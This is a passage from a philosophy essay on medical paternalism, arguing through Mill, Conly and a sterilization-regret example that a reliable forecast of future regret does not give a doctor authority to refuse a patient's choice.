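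A doctor might show a 25-year-old woman who wants to be sterilized a forecast, known to be reliable, that she will regret it at 40. If she believes the forecast and changes her mind, there is nothing to override. She may instead believe it and still want the operation, because the fifteen years before the regret matter more to her or because she rejects the values she will hold at 40. In that case she has made no forecasting error, and a doctor who refuses her is imposing a view about which of her values should count.

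If she doesn't believe the forecast, she is more like the man on the bridge. Overriding her is easiest to defend in this case, particularly if she would agree once she saw the evidence. But the man would see at once that the bridge was unsafe, whereas she may be unable to check the forecast for fifteen years and would have to give up control of her body on someone else's word.

Being right about what someone will want also doesn't give a person the authority to decide for her. If an accountant correctly predicts that his client will regret lending money to her brother, he may say so, but he may not block the payment. Mill's reason for leaving a decision to the person it affects is that she bears the consequences. If a doctor refuses to sterilize a patient, it is the patient who will have to carry any pregnancy that follows.

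A rule can also be unfair when the predictions behind it are correct. Even if the Medicaid waiting period prevented regret, it would restrict only poorer women, though wealthier women can make the same mistake.

Conly would reply that respect for a person's autonomy is little comfort if one bad decision makes her unhappy for decades. This argument is somewhat persuasive when a choice would destroy most of a person's later freedom. Even Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would permanently give up their liberty. Sterilization, by contrast, rules out one important possibility but leaves a woman free to direct the rest of her life. Refusing her the procedure may commit her to raising a child, which is just as hard to undo.
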